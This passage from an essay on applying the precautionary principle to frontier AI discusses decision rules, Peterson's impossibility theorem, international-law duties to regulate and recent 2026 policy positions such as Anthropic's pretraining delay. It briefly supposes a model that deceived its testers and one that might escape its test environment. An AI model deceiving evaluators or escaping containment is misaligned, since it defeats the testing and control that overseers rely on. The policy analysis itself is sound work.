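Gardiner applied these conditions to insurance and climate change, and extending them to AI is an interpretation. The condition about likelihoods holds in part. Nobody has reliable figures for the chance of an AI catastrophe, but evaluators make rough judgements, as METR did about Anthropic's models. Such judgements are much harder for models that do not exist yet. The requirement that threats be realistic excludes those with no credible mechanism, but not misalignment in general, which developers themselves take seriously enough to assess.

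A catastrophe would be unacceptable. But the minimum that maximin guarantees also has to be acceptable, or there is little reason to give up anything for it. It is doubtful that the −400 guaranteed in the first table is acceptable, and in the second table delay guarantees nothing better than −1000.

The condition about gains is the hardest for AI to meet. It holds in the first table because training now gains at most 2 points over delay. In reality, as *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (Stefánsson 2018) notes, AI promises fewer traffic deaths and more accurate medical diagnoses, and a patient with an undiagnosed illness would care a great deal about a more accurate diagnosis. How much people would lose depends on the precautionary measure. A six-month delay postpones the benefits, whereas a permanent ban gives them up, so Gardiner's conditions support a short delay much better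 than a ban.

Jonathan Aldred, whom the encyclopedia also cites, takes the condition about gains to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no potential gain can outweigh them. This is persuasive when the gains are profit or convenience, but when lives are at stake on both sides, it also requires the moral claim that a catastrophe such as extinction is worse than any number of separate deaths.

Some supporters of precaution prefer minimax regret to maximin because it gives some weight to lost benefits. The encyclopedia illustrates the difference with Sven Ove Hansson's example of a dying lake. Adding iron acetate might save the lake, might be unnecessary or might fail, and would in any case harm animals that drink the water. If the lake's death counts as −12 and the harm to animals as −5, the worst outcome is −17 with the chemical and −12 without it, so the maximin choice is to do nothing.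 The minimax regret choice is to add the chemical, since doing nothing could turn out 7 points worse than adding it, while adding it could turn out at most 5 points worse than doing nothing. Hansson considers doing nothing the precautionary choice. In the AI example, the minimax regret choice is delay in the first table but training now in the second, where delay could turn out 1010 points worse and training now only 600.

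### Peterson's theorem

Peterson's impossibility theorem of 2006 is meant to apply to every prescriptive version, whichever decision rule it uses. He looked for a minimal requirement that any supporter of precaution would accept and proved that it conflicts with three others. In the terms used by Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, the four are, roughly:

- Minimal precaution: if two options could lead to equally bad catastrophes, neither of them negligibly unlikely, and one option is sufficiently more likely to do so, prefer the other.
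- Dominance: if one option turns out at least as well as another whatever happens, do not prefer the other.
- Total order: preferences cover every pair of options and are transitive, so that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- The Archimedean condition: if a good outcome becomes less likely and a less good one more likely, some non-negligible reduction in the chance of catastrophe would make up for it exactly.

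Stefánsson proves a stronger version that drops dominance and requires only that some benefits at least make up for some added risk. His proof also makes the source of the conflict easier to see. Suppose one percentage point of extra risk is "sufficient" for minimal precaution to rule out an option. A developer considers cutting its safety tests in ten steps, each adding a tenth of a percentage point of risk and bringing benefits large enough to make up for it. Each step is acceptable, so if the developer's preferences are transitive, all ten together are acceptable. But together they add a full percentage point, which minimal precaution forbids.

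Boyer-Kassem accepts the theorem's logic but rejects its premises. He objects to its treatment of uncertainty because it assumes a known list of possible outcomes, whereas precaution matters most when some outcomes are a surprise, as with the damage chlorofluorocarbons did to the ozone layer. He also objects to the Archimedean condition, because people who think no benefit can compensate for a catastrophe have no reason to accept it.

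His remaining objection is that minimal precaution takes into account only the most likely catastrophe for each option. He imagines a leaking nuclear plant and two ways to repair it. To put illustrative numbers on his example, suppose the first method kills the repair team in one scenario, with a probability of 20 per cent, and the second kills them in five scenarios, with a probability of about 10 per cent each. The second method is clearly more dangerous, with a total risk of about 50 per cent, but minimal precaution recommends it because its most likely catastrophe is less probable than the first method's.

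Peterson (2017), in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, replied that he could answer each objection. He largely succeeded on uncertainty, pointing out that the theorem requires only that a ranking of outcomes exists, not that the decision-maker knows it. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent*, accepted this for likelihoods but maintained that some outcomes might be impossible to compare in value, however much anyone learned.

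Stefánsson answers the nuclear example well by merging scenarios with identical outcomes and applying minimal precaution only where each option has a single possible catastrophe. A general principle is faulty if it gives bad advice even in these simple cases. Boyer-Kassem's complaint that nobody has explained which scenarios to merge still applies to more complicated cases, but the theorem doesn't depend on those cases.

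Only the objection to the Archimedean condition survives. Boyer-Kassem quotes Peterson as conceding that the intuition behind the condition "is at odds with the precautionary principle". In *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, Stewart (2024) tries to answer this objection by proving a version of the theorem without dominance or total order, which allows for options that nobody can rank against each other. The proof assumes only that, in at least one pair of options, the one with a sufficiently higher risk of catastrophe is still acceptable. This assumption is very weak, but it comes close to denying minimal precaution, which says that no such pair exists. Stewart's proof therefore shows that the rule conflicts with even a little trade-off reasoning, but it gives the rule's supporters no new reason to accept any.

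The theorem shows that nobody can consistently follow minimal precaution and also trade small amounts of catastrophic risk for ordinary benefits, but it does not show that the precautionary principle contradicts itself. Boyer-Kassem regards the choice between minimal precaution and such trade-offs as a question of how one values outcomes, not of rationality. Stefánsson considers refusing all such trade-offs too implausible to take seriously, and uses AI as his example. He says people know about the warnings of existential risk, yet most happily endorse AI research because of its benefits. This is some evidence that people accept the trade-off, though some may not believe the warnings.

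### Stefánsson's limits

Stefánsson criticizes a version of the principle that serves as a partial decision rule, applying only under scientific uncertainty and leaving other choices to other rules. His results cover cases in which people can say that one outcome is more likely than another, even if they cannot give probabilities. They do not cover complete ignorance, in which people cannot make even that comparison, so a supporter could reserve the principle for such cases. But Stefánsson thinks we are almost never completely ignorant, so the principle would then rarely apply.

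A supporter could instead replace minimal precaution with a fixed limit. If two options risk equally bad catastrophes, and only one option's chance of catastrophe is above the limit, the supporter would prefer the other. This rule is compatible with transitive preferences and allows some trade-offs below the limit. But Stefánsson proves that, combined with those trade-offs, it violates a condition he calls sub-alternative dominance, which says that if you prefer one plan to another in every part, and the parts do not interact, you should prefer it as a whole. For example, someone who would rather live in Boston than Miami in each season should prefer to live in Boston all year.

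Stefánsson gives the example of a regulator who finds each of several farm chemicals acceptable but the whole set unacceptable, even though the chemicals do not interact. The same would happen to a regulator who licensed AI models one at a time. Suppose the limit is a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe and each of ten models carries an independent risk of 0.5 per cent. Every model passes, but the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is about 4.9 per cent. To avoid this, Stefánsson says, the regulator would have to consider at once every product that might ever need approval, which is not feasible. Keeping a running total of the risk would be more practical, but it would make approval depend on the order of applications. The regulator would license the first two models and refuse the third, although it was no more dangerous.

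## Building a coherent precautionary position on advanced AI

### The legal argument for a duty to regulate

Barring an excuse for delay does not give a government a reason to act, so anyone who wants a precautionary policy on AI needs a further argument. Druzin and colleagues offer the most developed one in law. They argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. In outline:

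1. Many AI experts think AI might cause human extinction, although scientists disagree about whether the threat is real.
2. Alarm at that level among experts is enough for a threat of serious or irreversible damage.
3. The precautionary principle is a general principle of international law, and it applies outside environmental protection.
4. Under the principle, a lack of full scientific certainty is not a valid reason for leaving such a threat unaddressed.
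5. States have duties of due diligence and a duty to protect life, and both extend to grave but uncertain threats.
6. So states must regulate AI.

A government could accept the first four premises and still decline to regulate, on the grounds that regulation would cost too much or would not work. The argument needs the duties in the fifth premise to show that the government is obliged to regulate.

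The case for due diligence relies largely on a 2011 advisory opinion from the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea about states that sponsor companies working on the deep seabed. Those states already had a general duty of due diligence, and the tribunal's seabed chamber held that it applies even where the scientific evidence is insufficient, so long as there are "plausible indications of potential risks". The precautionary principle stopped states from using uncertainty to escape this existing duty, so in that setting the argumentative version does help to produce an obligation.

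The argument needs a prior duty that covers AI development, and Druzin and colleagues find one in the right to life. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, held in 2019 that states must exercise due diligence against "reasonably foreseeable threats" to life. The threats need not be imminent. In a case against Australia, the committee considered danger from rising seas 10 to 15 years ahead. Human rights law does not bind AI companies directly, but it requires states to regulate them. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights has also held that a state can be responsible for significant damage abroad caused by activities on its territory. If that carries over to AI, the countries where the leading developers work would owe a duty to people in other countries.

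These rulings apply to AI only by analogy, and the analogy is imperfect. The committee endorsed the precautionary approach to environmental degradation, climate change and unsustainable development. The European Court of Human Rights has required states to guard against disasters that have not yet happened, but its cases concerned hazards such as a waste site and a reservoir near people's homes. Nobody doubts that a reservoir can flood, but experts disagree about whether AI could cause extinction. In an older case about protecting individuals from crime, the same court required "a real and immediate risk" to life, a standard the threat from AI would probably not meet.

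The principle's legal status outside environmental law is also disputed. Druzin and colleagues point to treaties on chemicals and biotechnology, and to the EU's General Court, which treats precaution as a general principle of EU law covering health and consumer safety. But in 1998 the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body found that outside environmental law the principle "still awaits authoritative formulation". In 2006 a WTO panel found no authoritative decision by an international court that recognised it as general or customary law. The law-of-the-sea tribunal held in 2024 that states must apply the precautionary approach to greenhouse gas emissions. This ruling strongly supports the principle, but it is again from environmental law.

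Druzin and colleagues ask whether the precautionary principle requires states to act or merely justifies action. They favour the stronger reading, partly because the Rio Declaration uses mandatory language. But the "shall not" in Principle 15 prohibits states from using scientific uncertainty as an excuse for delay, without requiring them to take any measure. The weaker reading has firmer support and would still be useful. In a dispute over asbestos, the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that a government setting health policy may rely in good faith on a respected minority of scientists. A country that restricted an AI product for safety reasons might use the same defence in a trade dispute, even if most experts thought the product safe.

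Governments have since shown more interest in a binding rule. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reports that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called in September for mandatory testing of frontier AI (the most capable models). The call is evidence that they want an obligation. Customary law would require them to believe they already have one, and the call is not evidence of that belief.

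Even if the obligation exists, it leaves most decisions open. States would have to assess the risk and set up a framework for licensing and supervision, but human rights courts let each state choose its own means. Druzin and colleagues also leave the form of AI regulation for others to work out.

### Filling in Steel's template

Steel's account of the precautionary principle includes a method for writing a precautionary rule. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his argumentative version, the Meta-Precautionary Principle, limits which prescriptive version a government may adopt. The prescriptive version is an if-then rule like Sandin and colleagues' template, with blanks for the harm condition, the knowledge condition and the precaution. Steel also requires proportionality, which consists of consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that the rule must not also recommend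 against the precaution it recommends. Efficiency means choosing the least costly precaution that the rule can consistently recommend.

He also gives an order for filling in the blanks. The regulator starts with a safety target, defines harm as failing to meet it, and then adopts the least demanding knowledge condition that produces a consistent rule. A developer deciding whether to train a model now or delay could follow the same steps, though this application to AI is an interpretation.

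If the target is to avoid a catastrophe on the scale of the −1000 in the earlier example, the least demanding knowledge condition would be that such a catastrophe is conceivable. Under that condition, the rule prohibits training now, because the model might be dangerous, but it also prohibits delay, because a careless rival might cause the catastrophe in the meantime. The condition has to be stricter, or the rule will prohibit the same precaution it prescribes.

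The developer might instead require specific evidence, such as a failed safety test or a known security weakness. If its last model deceived testers, and it knows only that it has rivals, the rule forbids training and allows delay. If it has good evidence that a careless rival is six months behind, the rule also counts against a year's delay, though probably not against six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives a rough idea of the real gaps. He writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Consistency therefore limits how long one developer can delay alone, but not a delay that also binds its rivals.

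Efficiency then favours the shortest delay that meets the target. If the developer can fix the problem in six weeks, the rule does not support a delay of six months. A delay too short to fix the problem should not count as a less burdensome precaution, since otherwise a token gesture would always be the least burdensome option.

Last, the developer has to check the rule against the Meta-Precautionary Principle. A rule whose knowledge condition required proof of danger would be consistent, since it would rarely recommend anything, but it would fail this check because uncertainty could justify postponing precautions indefinitely.

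The method avoids the paralysis that Sunstein describes only when the evidence for the two threats differs. If the cases against the developer's own model and against its rival are equally strong, no knowledge condition will separate them, and the developer has to find a different measure, such as an agreement with the rival. The method also doesn't determine the safety target, so a developer that set it low enough could train any model.

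### Red, amber and green lights

Opponents of precautionary regulation often invoke an innovation principle, which asks regulators to consider how their rules would affect innovation. Kaivanto argues that the precautionary and innovation principles give AI regulators compatible guidance, provided both are in their weak forms. On his reading, both weak forms require regulators to consider the harm from each of the two possible mistakes.

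His model uses signal detection theory, which deals with decisions based on noisy evidence. The decision depends on the ratio of the expected loss from wrongly stopping the innovation to the expected loss from wrongly allowing it. The regulator should show a red light when this ratio is small enough, a green light when it is large enough, and an amber light in between, which means waiting and monitoring.

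Suppose that wrongly blocking an AI model costs $10 billion and wrongly allowing it costs $1 trillion. If the chance that the model is dangerous is 1 per cent, the expected cost of blocking it is $9.9 billion and the expected cost of allowing it is $10 billion. The ratio of the first to the second is about 1, so further information would be especially valuable. At a 10 per cent chance of danger the ratio falls to 0.09, which points towards red, and at 0.1 per cent it rises to about 10, which points towards green.

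Kaivanto recommends regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test AI for a limited time and on a limited scale. These limits keep the harm from a mistake low enough for an amber light, and the regulator and the company learn more about the real ratio. They can then adapt the rules, the product or the business model to avoid a red light.

The two principles are reconciled partly by definition. If both mean "count both kinds of error", they could hardly conflict, but the people who invoke them in politics usually mean something stronger. The sandbox also works only if the harm stays inside it, which is a reasonable assumption for a tool that screens job applicants. For a model that might escape its test environment, or that thieves might copy, a short trial does not guarantee a small loss. When the possible loss is extinction, the harm from wrongly allowing the model is so large that the decision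 depends almost entirely on its probability, which is what people know least about.

### Three positions from late 2026

Three recent positions on frontier AI fill in the template differently. The MONITOR Act, a bill by US senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The European Commission's scientific advisers and its ethics group set out their position on 16 November in the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. The third position is Anthropic's decision to delay the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data.

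| | Threat | Evidence needed | Measure | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Dangerous advanced models | No prior sign of danger; the rule covers advanced models as a class | Approval before release | Mandatory, if enacted |
| EU advisers | High-risk, highly autonomous or hard-to-reverse deployments | A judgement that a deployment is of this kind | Stronger testing, human oversight and effective safeguards | Recommended |
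| Anthropic | Weak security for model weights; inadequate alignment | No incident; the company's judgement that it needed a higher standard | Delay of at least six weeks | Voluntary |

None of the three approaches waits for proof of harm, but they apply at different stages. Approval before release would come after training, when the developer may already be using the model internally and thieves could steal its weights, the numbers that make it work. The EU advisers concentrate on deployment and let lower-risk uses move faster. They treat "difficult-to-reverse" deployments more strictly, which is close to the Rio Declaration's concern with irreversible damage. Anthropic's delay applies before the model exists, so nobody can test it yet.

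The delay fits Sandin's definition of a precaution well, assuming Anthropic had good reasons for concern. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) had named loss of control and misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism among the risks, and argued that capabilities should advance slowly enough for prevention to keep up.

By that standard, a six-week delay achieves very little. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. The estimate is presumably so low because Anthropic continued its other research, which means the next model can start from better methods when training resumes.

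The group expects a waiting period between developing a model and using it for AI research to slow AI progress more than a pause in pretraining would. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment. The group estimates that keeping it throughout the rapid phase of AI progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and that the 60 to 90 days Amodei proposes for legislation would delay it by about two months. These are medians of very wide distributions, but the comparison suggests that a pause in pretraining is a poor way to slow AI down.

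However, Amodei said the six weeks were mainly for improving the security of the weights and the model's alignment, rather than for slowing AI down. The estimate does not measure security or alignment. By that standard, the delay succeeded if the improvements were ready by January and would not have been ready without it. An outside evaluator could check this, which would be a better test of the delay than the number of days.

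Lifland's larger disagreement with Amodei is about consistency. Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He expects a long pause to end in catastrophe. Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate a slowdown with China. Development would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race. With an agreement, the decision to pause would no longer depend on what a rival might do, but the pause would have to begin before anyone knew whether an agreement was possible. Lifland accepts that risk because he thinks making AI safe will take many years, whereas Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small without a pause.

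### Whether cost-benefit analysis does all the work

The precautionary principle may seem redundant once a regulator has specified the threat, the evidence and the cheapest adequate measure. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Greg Bognar makes a version of this objection. He compares Gardiner's restricted maximin rule with an ordinary expected value calculation that treats all outcomes as equally likely when nobody knows the probabilities. The two give the same results wherever Gardiner's rule applies, and the expected value calculation also covers other cases, so Bognar thinks we can do without the precautionary rule.

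Treating unknown outcomes as equally likely is a weak basis for a decision, because the answer depends on how someone lists them. In the earlier example with a rival, giving the three scenarios equal probabilities makes training now better on average than delay, at about −327 against −464. But suppose an analyst splits "model is dangerous" into "dangerous through misuse" and "dangerous through misalignment", with the same scores in each. With four equally likely scenarios, delay is better, at −448 against −495, even though nothing about the world has changed. Hansson calls this kind of mistake the tuxedo fallacy, because it means treating real life as if it were a casino with known odds.

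An economist can avoid the problem by using best-guess probabilities, which makes the objection much stronger. Steel's efficiency requirement involves comparing costs, and a sensible choice of safety target takes into account what people would give up to meet it. The difference is that the target, once chosen, limits later trade-offs. Druzin and colleagues rely on a similar distinction between cost-effectiveness analysis, which is used to find the cheapest way to reach a given goal, and cost-benefit analysis, which also covers whether the goal is worth reaching. They note that Sunstein, the principle's best-known critic, accepts a large margin of safety against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, as long as regulators use the least costly means.

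Supporters of precaution therefore face an awkward choice. If a safety target never overrides a cost-benefit analysis, it is redundant as a standard for decisions. If it does, it forbids some risks whose expected benefits exceed their expected costs, and Stefánsson's objections to fixed limits apply. A supporter can reasonably accept these drawbacks when the risk is extinction, because there would be no chance to correct a mistake.

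Even where the two approaches agree, the principle may still be useful in practice. The encyclopedia replies to the redundancy objection that ordinary risk management allows precaution but does not require it, and tends to neglect it. An official who is free to use a best guess can also decide that the figures are too poor to use, and a precautionary rule removes that option.

### Reversing the burden of proof

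Cost-benefit analysis also doesn't settle what happens when neither side can make its case. Suppose a rule allows an AI model only if its risk of catastrophe is below 0.1 per cent, and the best evidence puts the risk between 0.01 and 1 per cent. The developer can go ahead if opponents have to show that the risk is above the limit, but must wait if the developer has to show that it is below. METR's mixed verdict on Anthropic's risk report could also lead to opposite decisions, depending on who has the burden of proof.

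Reversing the burden of proof also changes who looks for evidence. The encyclopedia cites the legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri's point that a company whose product counts as safe until someone proves otherwise may deliberately avoid studying it. If the company has to show that the product is safe, it has a reason to do the research. The international judge Christopher Weeramantry, dissenting in a case about nuclear tests, made the related point that the party creating the danger may hold most of the information about it. Both arguments apply strongly to AI because developers control access to their models.

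International law does not generally reverse the burden of proof. In a 2010 ruling on pulp mills on the River Uruguay, the International Court of Justice held that a precautionary approach does not by itself reverse it. Individual treaties can, however. For example, a 1992 convention on the north-east Atlantic required states that wanted to keep the option of dumping radioactive waste to report scientific studies showing that the dumping would be harmless.

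Druzin and colleagues would put the burden of proof on AI developers and keep products off the market until their potential adverse effects "are fully understood". That standard is too high, because nobody fully understands even the models already in use. Reversing the burden requires only a threshold that developers can meet with good evidence. Arcuri suggests sharing the burden: regulators would first offer some evidence of a serious threat, and developers would then have to provide information about their product. The MONITOR Act's effect would depend on similar details. If the agency had to approve every model it could not show to be dangerous, the government would still bear the burden, despite the approval requirement.

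The argument about rivals is harder to fit into this scheme. A developer that claims delay would let a careless competitor cause a catastrophe is asking for permission to take a risk, so it should have to support the claim. But the competitor holds much of the evidence, so Weeramantry's reason for reversing the burden does not apply. A government that can inspect both companies can judge the claim better, and it can also make the competitor wait.
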